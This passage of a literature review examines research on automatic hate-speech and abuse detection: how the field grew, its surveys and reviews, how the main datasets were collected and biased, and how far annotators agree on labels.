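Researchers usually attribute this growth to pressure to do something about online abuse. The organisers of the 2017 workshop wrote of a surge in abuse that governments, platforms and individuals were struggling to deal with. *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021) adds that human moderators could not keep up with the volume of posts and that the work harmed their mental health. Introductions to papers are weak evidence of motive, since researchers always have to justify their topic. The workshop's list of supporters is better evidence that companies with comment sections wanted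 this research. Google, Amazon, Bloomberg and the New York Times helped to pay for the workshop, and its programme committee included staff from Facebook, Apple, Uber and Airbnb.

Twitter made the work possible for people outside those companies. About 47% of the data in the studies that Jahan and Oussalah reviewed came from Twitter, compared with 12% from Facebook and 9% from YouTube. Bäumler and colleagues suggest that researchers used Twitter so much because access to its posts was cheap and fairly open, and because tweets are short enough to label quickly. But researchers were already studying abuse on Twitter in 2012, so access to tweets can't explain why the growth began in 2017.

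The timing fits neural networks much better, but they can't have caused most of the growth. Jahan and Oussalah found no deep learning papers on the subject before 2017, and from then on the number nearly doubled each year. Yet only 96 of the 437 papers from the later period used deep learning. Without those 96, papers still appeared at more than twenty times the rate Jahan and Oussalah found for 2010–2016. The most common method in their collection was the support vector machine, which Mehdad and Tetreault had already used in 2016. Neural networks did give people a reason to revisit old datasets, and they probably kept the growth going.

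In 2016, the year of the Yahoo study, Zeerak Waseem and Dirk Hovy published 16,914 tweets labelled as racist, sexist or neither. Other researchers could download the labels and start work at once, which they could not do with Yahoo's training data. By March 2021 the collection had about 680 citations, and a 2017 collection of about 25,000 tweets by Thomas Davidson and colleagues had 965. Jahan and Oussalah remark that such citation counts reflect how easy a dataset is to use rather than how good it is.

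Nobata and colleagues had a different sort of influence, both on later surveys and through a workshop. Schmidt and Wiegand repeatedly rely on the Yahoo results when they compare features, and Jahan and Oussalah list the Yahoo definition of hate speech beside those of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. Joel Tetreault, of the Yahoo team, organised the 2017 workshop with Waseem, Hovy and the media scholar Wendy Hui Kyong Chun. Nobata, Mehdad and Djuric, who had all left Yahoo by then, sat on its programme committee.

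Neither paper should be credited with the surge. Several other large datasets appeared in 2017, including one of more than 115,000 Wikipedia comments labelled for personal attacks and one of 35,000 tweets labelled for harassment. Labelling on that scale takes months, so some of these teams had probably started before the 2016 papers could have influenced them. Most likely, platforms and governments gave researchers a reason to work on the problem, Twitter provided the text, and the first public datasets made it easy to join in. The competitions then made it even easier.

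### The surveys of 2017 and 2018

A field growing this fast needs surveys. Schmidt and Wiegand wrote theirs for newcomers and arranged it by the kind of evidence a classifier uses, from words and characters to images and a user's past posts. It is a narrative review, in which reviewers choose the literature by their own judgement and don't describe a search that others could repeat.

They largely agree with the Yahoo study on the basic features. Their survey is most useful where it points out gaps in testing. For example, several teams had used syntactic features, but only Burnap and Williams had measured how much these helped. Results on other clues conflicted. One study of Instagram found that posts with more comments were more likely to involve hate speech, and another found the opposite.

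Schmidt and Wiegand also explain why text alone may not be enough. A comment that tells someone to put on lipstick could be friendly advice or, if its target is a teenage boy, an attack on his sexuality. In 2012, Karthik Dinakar and colleagues tried to detect such attacks with a program that compared a comment with about 200 hand-written stereotypes, such as the idea that lipstick is for girls, and with the gender of the person addressed. This worked only for one narrow type of bullying, and extending it to others would have taken a lot of manual work. Schmidt and Wiegand knew of no other attempt to detect hate speech with a knowledge base of this kind.

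A reader can't tell what Schmidt and Wiegand's survey left out or why. Its timing was also unlucky, because it organised the field around hand-built features in the same year that researchers began to use neural networks, which learn their own features from the text.

In 2018, Fortuna and Nunes published *A Survey on Automatic Detection of Hate Speech in Text*, a systematic review, in which reviewers state where they searched and how they chose what to include. They compared definitions of hate speech from scientific papers, social networks and other organisations, and proposed their own, which includes subtle attacks and attacks disguised as humour. Bäumler and colleagues still used this definition in 2025. Jahan and Oussalah highlight Fortuna and Nunes's conclusion that comparisons between methods may be biased without standard datasets. Nobata and colleagues had made the same complaint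 in 2016.

Fortuna and Nunes did their review at the end of 2017, so it covers only the first year of the surge. For a while, no survey as broad replaced it. When Jahan and Oussalah looked for earlier surveys in December 2020, they found 2,100 records, read 39 in full and accepted only seven as surveys of the subject. Five were narrative, and the two systematic ones were Fortuna and Nunes's review and a review of datasets by Poletto and colleagues.

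### Two systematic reviews from 2021

Jahan and Oussalah aimed to fill that gap by following PRISMA, a reporting standard from medicine that requires reviewers to count the records they exclude at each stage. Their search returned 44,030 records, and 33,670 remained after a program removed duplicates. Screening titles and abstracts reduced these to 1,329, which two reviewers read in full to select the final 463. Readers can therefore see how many papers were removed at each stage, which they can't do with a narrative survey.

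Jahan and Oussalah found that about half the work was on English, and 73% of it used supervised learning, in which a classifier learns from labelled examples. Researchers had tried 24 combinations of neural architecture and features, but few had compared them properly. Of 1,039 "hate speech" projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, Jahan and Oussalah found only 53 that people regularly maintained and copied.

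Jahan and Oussalah's main conclusion about methods is that deep learning usually beats older classifiers and that BERT usually beats other deep learning models. This may well be right, but they based it on published scores taken at face value. One of their chief examples is a 2017 neural system by Pinkesh Badjatiya and colleagues, with an F1 of 0.93. Arango and colleagues had shown in 2019 that a mistake in the experiment inflated that score. Later in their review, Jahan and Oussalah report that the system's published code achieves an F1 of 0.78, but they don't comment on the difference. They also misreport the 98% precision of Ying Chen and colleagues' 2012 system as 98% accuracy.

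This is a general limitation of PRISMA, which makes the selection of papers transparent but does not correct errors in them. A review's table can therefore include flawed experiments that meet the selection criteria along with sound ones.

Balayn and colleagues asked whether computer scientists were studying the same thing as psychologists. They collected 219 computer science papers by searching five libraries at the end of 2018, following up the references in what they found, and adding papers from 2019 and 2020 while revising. They compared all of these papers with psychological work on how people define and perceive aggression, hate and related behaviour.

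The two literatures did not match well. Psychologists find that judgements depend on who is speaking, who is being addressed and what the listener has experienced. A person who often faces racial prejudice may perceive a sentence as more hateful than someone who doesn't. Most detectors use only the text. Balayn and colleagues argue that such mismatches lead to technical faults. For instance, if researchers collect abusive posts by searching for particular words, a classifier learns that abuse contains those words and misses abuse in coded language. They also cite a test by Arango and colleagues in which a model's F1 fell from 70 on its own dataset to 21.1 on another.

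The psychological half of the review is less systematic than the computing half. Balayn and colleagues searched mainly within social psychology and cite only some of what they considered, aiming to cover every topic rather than every paper. This is reasonable for building a taxonomy, but it makes it harder to tell whether psychologists agree with each other enough for the comparison to hold. The computing papers it covers also date mostly from before BERT became popular. The review criticizes the field's inconsistent terms but introduces a new one, "online conflictual language", because no existing term seemed neutral enough, and later surveys have mostly kept using "hate speech".

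In the same year, Yin and Zubiaga reviewed how well detectors work outside their own datasets, and Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed the training data. From then on, complaints that the field's scores were unreliable were widespread in the literature.

### Had the field grown too fast?

In *Directions for NLP Practices Applied to Online Hate Speech Detection*, Fortuna, Domínguez and colleagues (2022) argued that research had grown too fast for its basic methods to mature. They said researchers had borrowed the train-and-test routine of other language tasks without asking whether it suited hate speech.

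Scoring a model on a test set assumes that future posts will resemble that set. Fortuna and colleagues give three reasons why they won't. Projects define hate speech differently. Hate speech is rare in random samples, so researchers collect posts from places where it is common, and the resulting datasets don't resemble ordinary traffic. Online language also changes quickly. A model can therefore score well by learning which words were common in one collection of hateful posts, without learning much about hate speech in general.

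This is a position paper. Fortuna and colleagues did no systematic search, and they picked studies that supported their case. Some of those studies are strong evidence, such as those in which scores fell after overlap between training and test data was removed. But a selection like this can't show how common the faults are, because ten well-known papers can have faults while hundreds of others are sound. Fortuna and colleagues also go further than their evidence when they conclude that current models can't detect hate speech without harming marginalised communities. Whether a detector does more harm than good depends on what a site does with its output and what would happen without it, and they don't make that comparison.

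Their explanation is still plausible. When dozens of teams enter the same competition within a few months, each has a strong incentive to raise its F1 score by another half point and almost none to check whether the labels make sense.

Wong asked whether anyone outside the field was using this research. The most cited publication on hate speech, the 2017 paper by Davidson and colleagues, had 2,861 citations in Google Scholar but only two in Overton, a database of policy documents from 188 countries. Wong suspected that a lack of ethical planning partly explained this limited use, and rated 48 "hate speech detection systems" against eight principles of responsible design.

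The title calls this a systematic review, though Wong also describes it as a position paper. Wong didn't run a new search but took the 48 systems from the tables in Jahan and Oussalah's review. Those tables list datasets, so what Wong rated was mostly how researchers had collected and documented their data. All 48 date from between 2016 and 2020. (The abstract links them to 37 publications and the main text to 38.)

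None of the 48 fully met the principle of accountability, which covers human oversight, the involvement of affected communities and approval by an ethics board, and 46 failed it outright. Thirty-nine met the principle of reliability, but Wong judged this largely by whether a published paper documented the work, so a detector could meet the standard and still be wrong half the time. The results for some other principles are hard to use because Wong numbers them differently in the definitions and in the results.

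The ratings don't show that poor ethics caused the lack of uptake, and Wong concedes that the review can't determine the cause. Testing the idea would require comparing datasets that people adopted with datasets they ignored. Citations in policy documents are also a poor measure of use in this field, because a platform could train its filter on Davidson and colleagues' tweets without any government report mentioning it.

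### The multi-label survey

By 2025 the literature was so large that reviewers were surveying small parts of it. Bäumler and colleagues covered only multi-label classification in English, where a detector can give one post several labels. For example, a post might insult a woman for her sex and her religion and also threaten her. Moderators choosing between a warning and a ban, or police looking for criminal threats, need to know more than whether the post is hateful.

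There are two common ways to turn this into a problem that ordinary classifiers can handle. One is to train a separate yes-or-no classifier for each label, which is simple but ignores that some labels tend to occur together. The other is to treat each combination of labels as its own class. Six labels allow up to 2⁶ = 64 combinations, many of which will have hardly any examples.

The reviewers searched four databases in April and May 2024 and found 703 results, of which only 17 were relevant. They found another 29 by checking the papers those 17 cited and the papers that cited them. The 46 publications contain 28 datasets and 24 models. The datasets differ in size, labels and underlying concepts, and the models were evaluated inconsistently, so the models can't simply be ranked against each other.

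Bäumler and colleagues' keyword search found a paper for only one of the 28 datasets. Papers for the other 27 came from following citations. They had left out the ACL Anthology because its search function was too limited, yet 14 of the 46 publications they collected came from it, more than from any database they searched. Any systematic review in this field that relies on keywords alone could have similar gaps.

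Following citations favours papers that are already well known. When the reviewers looked for newer papers that cited the first 17, they considered only those with more than 50 citations, which few recent papers could have reached. The newest datasets in the survey are from 2023, a cut-off the reviewers attribute to their search method. The survey is therefore a good guide to what people had built by about 2022 but a poor guide to later work.

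### Reviews, replications and meta-analyses

None of this work tells us how much better one method is than another on average. The standard tool for that is a statistical meta-analysis, which combines results from separate studies. For each study, the analyst needs an effect size, such as the gain in F1 when BERT replaces a support vector machine on the same test set, and a standard error, which measures how far that gain might be off by chance. More precise studies get more weight:

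pooled effect = sum of (weight × effect) / sum of weights, where weight = 1 / (standard error)²

Suppose one study finds a gain of 2 points with a standard error of 1, and another finds a gain of 8 points with a standard error of 2. Their weights are 1 and 0.25, so the pooled gain is (2 + 2) / 1.25 = 3.2 points, below the simple average of 5. An analyst would also check whether the studies differ by more than chance can explain. If they do, the average may hide that a method works on some kinds of data and not on others.

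Jahan and Oussalah's tables can't be used for this. They list precision, recall and F1 for dozens of systems, but with many gaps and no standard errors, and most of the systems were tested on different data. Jahan and Oussalah conclude that BERT is superior because almost everyone who compared it with other neural models found it so. Counting wins this way gives a half-point gain the same weight as a ten-point gain. It also relies on researchers reporting the comparisons their models lost, and a team with a new model has little reason to do that, or to spend much time tuning the older model it is meant to beat.

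Most of the research on overstated scores consists of replications and cross-dataset tests, though people sometimes call it meta-analysis. In a replication, researchers repeat an experiment, often with a suspected mistake corrected, to see whether the score holds up. In a cross-dataset test, they train a detector on one collection and test it on another. Both can produce stronger evidence than a survey, because researchers check a score instead of copying it into a table. But they tend to replicate the systems with the most impressive results, which are the most likely to contain a mistake or a lucky split of the data. The drops they find are therefore probably larger than they would be for a typical paper.

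## What are the main datasets, and how were they collected?

Replications and cross-dataset tests depend on what the datasets contain, which depends mostly on how researchers found the texts. Vidgen and Derczynski (2020), in *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, estimated that abuse probably makes up less than 1% of ordinary online content, but it averaged 36.7% in the 63 training datasets they reviewed. Nearly all dataset builders deliberately searched for abuse, and where they searched affected what a detector could learn.

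According to Vidgen and Derczynski, three datasets dominated the field. Waseem and Hovy (2016), in *Hateful Symbols or Hateful People?*, released the racist and sexist tweets that many later teams used. Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, tried to separate hate speech from merely offensive tweets. Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016), in *Ex Machina*, labelled personal attacks in discussions about Wikipedia articles, and Jigsaw used an extended version of their data for a Kaggle competition.

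Founta, Djouvas and colleagues (2018), in *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior*, started from a random stream of tweets. Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, built the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID) from tweets, and it supplied the data for OffensEval 2019. *Offensive Language Detection on Social Media Using XLNet* (2025) still relies on OLID.

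| Dataset | Texts | Labels | How they found the texts | Abusive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 16,914 tweets | Racist, sexist, neither | 17 search terms | 32% |
| Davidson and colleagues | 24,802 tweets | Hate speech, offensive, neither | A list of hateful terms | 5% hate speech, 76% offensive |
| Wulczyn and colleagues | 115,737 Wikipedia comments | Personal attack or not | Random sample plus blocked users | 11.7% |
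| Jigsaw's Kaggle set | 312,737 Wikipedia comments | Toxic, severely toxic, obscene, threat, insult, identity hate | As above, extended | 9.6% |
| Founta and colleagues | 80,000 tweets | Abusive, hateful, spam, normal | Random sample plus likely abuse | 18.5% of judgements |
| OLID | 14,100 tweets | Offensive or not, then type and target | Common phrases and political keywords | 33% |

The figures for the Kaggle set's size and share of abusive comments come from *Detection of Abusive Language* by Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), who count a comment as abusive if it has any of the six labels.

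### Searching for keywords

Waseem and Hovy first searched Twitter by hand for slurs and other terms about religious, sexual, gender and ethnic minorities. They noted which words and hashtags were common in hateful tweets, along with a few prolific users, and chose 17 search terms. One was the hashtag of *My Kitchen Rules*, an Australian cooking show whose female contestants attracted sexist tweets. They collected 136,052 tweets over two months and labelled 16,914 of them, but don't explain how they chose which to label.

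The search terms determined the proportions of the classes, so the proportions were not realistic, although Waseem and Hovy left the classes unbalanced "to provide as realistic a data set as possible". The terms also affected the classifier they trained. The character sequences that most strongly indicated sexism included "kat" and "ka", and Kat seems to have been a contestant on the show. A detector trained on this data might well flag a fan's praise of Kat's cooking as sexist. For racism, most of the top sequences were fragments of "Islam" and "Muslim".

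Davidson and colleagues used a longer list from Hatebase, a website where people record words and phrases they consider hate speech. They searched for tweets containing these terms, then downloaded the timelines of the 33,458 people who had written them, 85.4 million tweets in all. From these they randomly sampled about 25,000 tweets that contained a listed term. The list was broad and included words like "bird" and "charlie", which brought in many harmless tweets.

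This design suits the question Davidson and colleagues were asking, which was how hate speech differs from other uses of the same words. It is much less suitable for training a general detector. Every tweet contains a listed term, so the dataset has no ordinary tweets without one and no hateful tweets that avoid the list. They recognised this problem, recommended a shorter, more precise list for anyone who had to use one, and called for training data that is hateful without relying on particular keywords.

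Zampieri and colleagues searched for common phrases, such as "you are" and "she is". They first tested nine searches on 300 tweets and dropped those that found little offensive content, such as "they are" (5.9% offensive). They wanted about 30% of the tweets to be offensive. Political keywords helped them reach that share, so half of the final dataset comes from searches such as "gun control" and "liberals". The offensive share ranged from 21% for "you are" to 59% for tweets that Twitter's filter had marked as unsafe. This last group is a slight problem because a detector trained on it partly learns to recognise what Twitter's filter could already find.

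OLID's labels have three levels. Annotators first decided whether a tweet was offensive, then whether the offence had a target or was general swearing, and finally whether the target was an individual, a group or something else, such as an organisation or an event. Each level has fewer examples than the one before. Only 395 training tweets are in the "something else" class, and both neural networks that Zampieri and colleagues tested had an F1 of 0 on that class.

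HatEval's organisers collected tweets by monitoring the accounts of likely victims, downloading the past tweets of known haters and searching for keywords. They labelled each tweet as hateful or not. They also labelled hateful tweets as aggressive or not, and as aimed at an individual or a group. Piot, Martín-Rodilla and Parapar (2024), in *MetaHate*, count 12,747 posts in the English part after removing duplicates.

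Combining collection methods did not remove the influence of the keywords. In their review of datasets, Poletto and colleagues looked for words far more frequent in HatEval's English tweets than in English generally. Words about American politics, such as "obama" and "maga", dominated the results. In the hateful tweets, words about immigrants stood out more than words about women, although the organisers had meant to cover both groups equally.

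### Starting from a random sample

A random sample avoids these problems, but it is expensive. Wulczyn and colleagues took 37,611 random comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and paid at least ten people to judge each one. Only 0.9% were personal attacks, so about 376,000 judgements identified roughly 340 attacks. That is enough to estimate how common attacks are, but too few to train a good classifier.

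They therefore added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. About 13,200 of these comments (16.9%) were attacks, which is around 97% of the attacks in the whole dataset. Attackers who were not blocked are therefore probably underrepresented, and Vidgen and Derczynski cite a finding that 82% of personal attacks on Wikipedia editors go unaddressed.

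An advantage of this design is that a classifier can't score well at detecting attacks just by recognising blocked users' favourite topics or writing style, because those users also wrote most of the clean comments in the dataset.

Founta and colleagues did something similar on Twitter, and Wiegand and colleagues call the approach boosted random sampling. It had four steps:

1. They collected 32 million tweets over 11 days in the spring of 2017 from a stream that carried 1% of Twitter's traffic.
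2. They removed spam, retweets, very short tweets and tweets that weren't in English.
3. They drew about 70,000 tweets at random.
4. They added about 10,000 tweets that contained at least one word from two lists of offensive terms and that sentiment software scored as strongly negative.

They report that abusive and hateful content made up only about 4% of the random part, but this figure seems to be a share of a combined set of 10,000 random and 10,000 boosted tweets. If 4% of judgements on the random part had been "abusive" or "hateful", the total for the whole dataset could not have exceeded 16%, even if every boosted tweet had been abusive, but it was 18.5%. The figures are consistent if the share was about 8% in the random part and close to 90% in the boosted part.

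On that reading, boosted tweets make up around three fifths of the abuse in the dataset, and every one of them contains a listed offensive word. The dataset also includes ordinary tweets, which is an improvement on keyword search alone, but a model trained on it learns about abuse mainly from tweets containing swear words. Insinuations and polite insults can enter only through the random part, which contains little abuse of any kind.

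Researchers who want to know how common abuse is can correct for boosting afterwards. *A large-scale crowdsourced analysis of abuse against women journalists and politicians* (2019) describes how. For one sample, the researchers drew 500 tweets from those that software had flagged as likely abuse and 500 from the rest, then weighted each tweet by how many others it represented. Suppose the software flags 2% of all tweets, and people judge 200 of the 500 flagged tweets and 10 of the 500 others to be abusive. The raw share is 21%. The corrected share is

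0.02 × (200 / 500) + 0.98 × (10 / 500) = 2.8%

This requires researchers to record how likely each tweet was to enter the sample, which they usually can't do when they collect tweets by keyword. The alternative is to pay for a very large random sample. HateDay later did this with tweets from a single day.

### Abuse written to order

Researchers can also have people write abusive texts for a dataset. Vidgen and Derczynski found four such synthetic datasets among the 63 they reviewed. For one, researchers asked children in a classroom to play assigned roles in a cyberbullying scenario. Platforms' terms of service don't restrict the sharing of such texts, and researchers know who wrote them, but the texts may not resemble real abuse.

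Vidgen and three co-authors built the dataset in *Learning from the Worst* (2021) by adversarial collection. Trained annotators wrote texts intended to fool a detector. The researchers added these texts to the training data and trained a new detector, which the annotators then tried to fool. After four rounds they had about 40,000 texts, 54% of them hateful.

The annotators also made small changes to existing texts, sometimes to reverse the correct label. "I can't stand Ruritanians" is hateful, but "I can't stand people who insult Ruritanians" isn't. A model that has only learned to associate Ruritanians with hate will get the second one wrong. Adversarial data is therefore good for correcting the shortcuts that models learn from data collected by keyword search. But it can't show how often people write such things, and what the annotators considered a difficult case depends partly on which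 detector they were trying to fool.

### Topic and author bias

Wiegand and colleagues looked for signs that the sampling method had affected published scores. They reduced the labels of six datasets to "abuse" and "no abuse" and ran the same simple classifier, FastText, on each. They also calculated the share of abusive texts in each dataset that contained a word from a list of abusive words, as a rough measure of how much of the abuse was explicit. Besides datasets already described, the six included Facebook comments from Kumar and colleagues and a small mixed collection from Razavi and colleagues.

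| Dataset | Sampling | Abuse containing an abusive word | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw's Kaggle set | Boosted random | 76.9% | 88.2 |
| Founta and colleagues | Boosted random | 75.9% | 87.3 |
| Razavi and colleagues | Boosted random | 64.7% | 83.3 |
| Warner and Hirschberg | By topic or keyword | 51.3% | 71.8 |
| Waseem and Hovy | By topic or keyword | 44.4% | 80.5 |
| Kumar and colleagues | By topic or keyword | 32.7% | 70.4 |

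As expected, the classifier mostly scored lower on datasets where less of the abuse was explicit. The exception was Waseem and Hovy's dataset, where it scored about nine points higher than on Warner and Hirschberg's even though a smaller share of the abuse was explicit.

To find out why, Wiegand and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how strongly a word is associated with abuse:

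PMI = log₂ (abusive share of posts containing the word / abusive share of all posts)

If 35% of all posts are abusive but 95% of those that mention "commentator" are, the word's PMI is log₂ (0.95 / 0.35) = 1.4. A word with no connection to abuse has a PMI of 0. In Founta and colleagues' data, the ten words with the highest PMI were almost all swearwords, slurs and insults. In Waseem and Hovy's data, they included "commentator", "football", "announcer" and "sport", because many of the sexist tweets were about whether women should commentate on football.

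Wiegand and colleagues then trained the classifier on Waseem and Hovy's tweets and ran it on 500 random tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them as abusive. The researchers read the tweets and found that at most 5% were abusive, so no more than about one in fourteen of the flags was correct.

They also removed words from Waseem and Hovy's dataset. F1 fell from 80.5 to 76.3 without the 17 search terms, and to 74.7 without 25 topic words such as "football". I find this less convincing than the football test.

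Removing 25 highly informative words from almost any dataset would lower the score, and Wiegand and colleagues don't report the same experiment on a boosted random sample for comparison.

The dataset is also biased towards a few authors. Two users wrote more than 70% of the sexist tweets and one wrote 99% of the racist ones, so a classifier can do well by recognizing how three people write. Wiegand and colleagues suggest limiting the number of posts per author. For topic bias, they suggest adding random tweets that contain words like "football", so that a classifier doesn't treat these words as signs of abuse.

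Their broader claim, that sampling by topic causes the bias in datasets, is harder to establish because the six datasets also differ in platform and labels. In 2020, other researchers applied both sampling strategies to one large dataset and found that the source of the text can matter more than the sampling strategy. This doesn't undermine the football test, but it suggests that boosted sampling won't remove all bias.

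*Hidden behind the obvious* (2022) agrees that boosted random samples are less biased, but argues that searching for slurs can be useful because a detector also needs examples of their harmless uses, as long as researchers make sure the data also contains enough implicit abuse. That is difficult with any of these methods. *Implicitly abusive language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder, 2021) proposed dividing implicit abuse into subtypes and working on each separately.

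### Languages and platforms

Vidgen and Derczynski and Poletto and colleagues both finished searching for datasets in early 2020, and they ended up with almost the same number.

| | Vidgen and Derczynski | Poletto and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Resources reviewed | 63 datasets | 64, including 8 word lists |
| English | 25 (40%) | 37 (58%) |
| Containing tweets | 39 (62%) | 32 (50%) |
| Included unavailable data? | No | Yes, 29 of the 64 |

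The two reviews probably differ on the English share partly because they counted datasets differently. When a paper presented data in three languages, Vidgen and Derczynski usually counted three datasets, while Poletto and colleagues counted one. No other language came close to English in either review. In Vidgen and Derczynski's, Arabic was second with six datasets, followed by Italian with five and German and mixed Hindi–English with four each. They found none in Russian, Farsi, Dutch or Finnish.

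The choice of platforms was just as narrow. Facebook appeared in six of the 63 datasets Vidgen and Derczynski reviewed, and Reddit and YouTube in one each. Tweets are short, so a detector trained on them may do worse on long comments. Vidgen and Derczynski also warn that researchers have sampled far-right communities more than far-left ones, so a detector may learn to recognize a right-wing style of writing as well as hate. Annotators apparently saw the whole conversation in only three of the datasets.

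Coverage has improved since then. Wang and colleagues reviewed 135 datasets in 2025, and *AfriHate*, from the same year, contains texts in 15 African languages, labelled by native speakers. New languages need their own data because a list of English slurs is little help in finding abuse in Hausa or Amharic.

### Disappearing tweets

Waseem and Hovy released only tweet IDs and labels. Anyone who wanted the text had to download each tweet from Twitter, and couldn't if the author or the platform had deleted it. This respects people's decision to delete what they wrote, but the dataset shrinks over time. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that another Twitter dataset lost more than 60% of its content within 12 months.

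Platforms remove abusive tweets more often than clean ones, and probably remove blatant abuse more often than subtle abuse, so the lost tweets aren't a random sample. Two teams that download the same dataset a year apart may therefore train on different proportions of abuse, and neither can exactly reproduce the other's result.

Copies of a dataset also differ for reasons other than deletion. Waseem and Hovy reported 5,355 racist or sexist tweets out of 16,914. Wiegand and colleagues used a version with fewer tweets (16,165) but more abusive ones (35.3%, or about 5,700). Deletion can't increase the number of abusive tweets, so somebody must have changed the labels or added tweets. Founta and colleagues' dataset has 80,000 tweets in their own paper, 59,357 in Wiegand and colleagues' and 91,950 in Piot and colleagues'. A score on "the Founta dataset" is hard to interpret unless the researchers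 say which version they used.

Zampieri and colleagues avoided the problem by releasing the text of the tweets in OLID, with usernames and links replaced by placeholders, so the dataset doesn't shrink as tweets are deleted. But they stored no tweet IDs or user information, so nobody can check OLID for the kind of author bias that Wiegand and colleagues found in Waseem and Hovy's data.

### Merging the datasets

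One way to use the many small datasets is to combine them. Piot and colleagues examined more than 60 and merged 36 into MetaHate, a collection of English social media posts labelled as hate or not. They couldn't include two editions of HASOC because they never received the required password, and for another dataset they could get the posts from the app Whisper but not the tweets.

Removing duplicates reduced the 36 datasets from 1,667,496 entries to 1,226,202, a loss of more than a quarter, which shows how much they overlap. One of the datasets was a merger of 18 others, and a third of its entries were duplicates before Piot and colleagues added it. Merging datasets without removing duplicates risks data leakage.

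Reconciling the definitions used in merged datasets is harder than removing duplicates. Piot and colleagues say that they don't treat merely offensive content as hate speech, but their MetaHate dataset includes OLID using its top-level label, which covers any offensive tweet. Only 1,152 of OLID's 4,640 offensive tweets (25%) target a group, and 551 are swearing with no target. Some of the insults to individuals may also be hate speech, but the untargeted swearing isn't. MetaHate also includes Wulczyn and colleagues' personal attacks, which may have nothing to do with the victim's identity. Its single label doesn't distinguish between these kinds of abuse.

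In MetaHate, the merged collection, 20.6% of posts count as hate. That figure mainly reflects which datasets Piot and colleagues merged and how the original researchers had searched for posts, though Piot and colleagues see it as consistent with the view that most online posts aren't hateful. They trained a BERT model on 80% of the posts and tested it on the other 20%, where it had a macro F1 of 0.80, against 0.74 for a support vector machine. These scores are useful baselines for work with MetaHate, but posts from the same sources appear on both sides of the split, so the model could still benefit from topics and keywords common in each dataset.

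## How far do people agree on what is abusive, and whose judgement do the labels record?

People often disagree about whether a comment is abusive, but most datasets don't show this because they keep only one label per comment. Of the 135 datasets that Wang and colleagues reviewed, 48 used a simple majority to settle disputes, 27 used extra annotators and eight used meetings. Nine left out the disputed texts. More than half (78) don't report who the annotators were, so a reader can't tell whose opinions a detector trained on them has learned.

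### Agreement across datasets

Ross, Rist and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring the Reliability of Hate Speech Annotations*, showed 20 German tweets about the refugee crisis to 56 internet users. For each tweet, they asked whether it was hate speech, whether Twitter should ban it and how offensive it was. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. The alphas were between 0.18 and 0.29, while Krippendorff recommends at least 0.80, or 0.66 where some uncertainty is acceptable.

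Of the 56 users, 25 saw Twitter's definition of hateful conduct above every tweet. They wanted to ban 33% of the tweets, compared with 18% among users who saw no definition, but seeing the definition didn't consistently raise agreement. The definition seems to have persuaded people that hate speech should be banned without helping them agree on which tweets were hate speech.

Other studies found somewhat more agreement. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, asked crowdworkers about English tweets. Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026), in *What Majority Labels Hide*, had three native speakers of each of three Arabic dialects judge 6,731 YouTube comments for sexism. The table also includes two older results, one on Wikipedia comments and one on 20,000 tweets, both cited in *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification*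 (2023).

| Texts | Question | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| German tweets, internet users | Hate speech, ban, offensiveness | alpha 0.18–0.29 |
| German tweets, researchers | Hate speech or not | alpha 0.38 |
| 20,000 English tweets | Toxicity on a four-point scale | kappa 0.25 |
| English tweets | Offensive to you? | kappa 0.30 |
| English tweets | Offensive to anyone? | kappa 0.48 |
| Wikipedia comments | Toxic or not | alpha 0.5 |
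| Arabic YouTube comments | Sexist or not | kappa 0.53 |

A collection with many obvious cases will produce more agreement than one full of borderline cases, so the datasets can't be ranked fairly by these figures. But all the figures are far below the kappa of 0.843 that Yahoo's trained raters reached in 2016.

### Why naming the kind of abuse is harder

The Yahoo raters agreed much less about the kind of abuse than about whether a comment was abusive. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) likewise reports that even when participants all considered a comment toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, say, a threat or an insult.

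Part of the explanation is that splitting a category creates new ways to disagree and removes none. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. The annotators disagreed on 950 test posts, about half of the total. On 405 of these, they differed only over whether the post was hate speech or offensive. Merging those two labels into "abusive" would therefore raise the share of unanimous posts from about 50% to about 71%.

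Kappa allows for the number of categories, though, so when kappa falls too, the line between the kinds of abuse must be harder to draw. HateXplain provides some evidence of this. Its annotators also marked the words that justified their choice, and for 58% of the pairs who split between "hate speech" and "offensive", more than half of the words marked by either annotator were marked by both. These pairs apparently read the post in the same way but set the threshold for hate speech in different places.

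In 57% of the disputed posts, at least one annotator thought the post was normal, so Muhumuza and colleagues go too far when they say that disagreement concentrates at the boundary between hate and offence. Posts labelled "offensive" did have the most disputes (68%), but "offensive" is the middle category, so annotators who reject it can choose either "normal" or "hate".

Some disagreements are also less serious than they look. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset about toxic comments in context, separates mistakes from answers that differ but are both correct, and from disagreements that follow from an earlier one. "I'll burn your house down, you idiot" is both a threat and an insult, so two annotators who agree about it can still choose different labels if the form accepts only one. And if one annotator considers a comment abusive and another considers it clean, they will also disagree on the kind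 of abuse, because the second has none to name. Better forms can remove these cases, but not the ones where people see a comment differently.

Wang and colleagues doubt that any set of categories could be complete. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's notion of an "ideal type", a deliberately simplified concept that keeps only what an observer cares about. A scheme built around insults, for example, may miss antisemitic conspiracy theories that contain no slurs. Wang and colleagues want researchers to write down their assumptions instead of seeking one definition for everyone. This is sensible, but it doesn't help much in choosing between two schemes. It is better to choose according to what the labels are for. For example, a site that deletes both threats and insults doesn't need annotators to distinguish them.

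### Experts and amateurs

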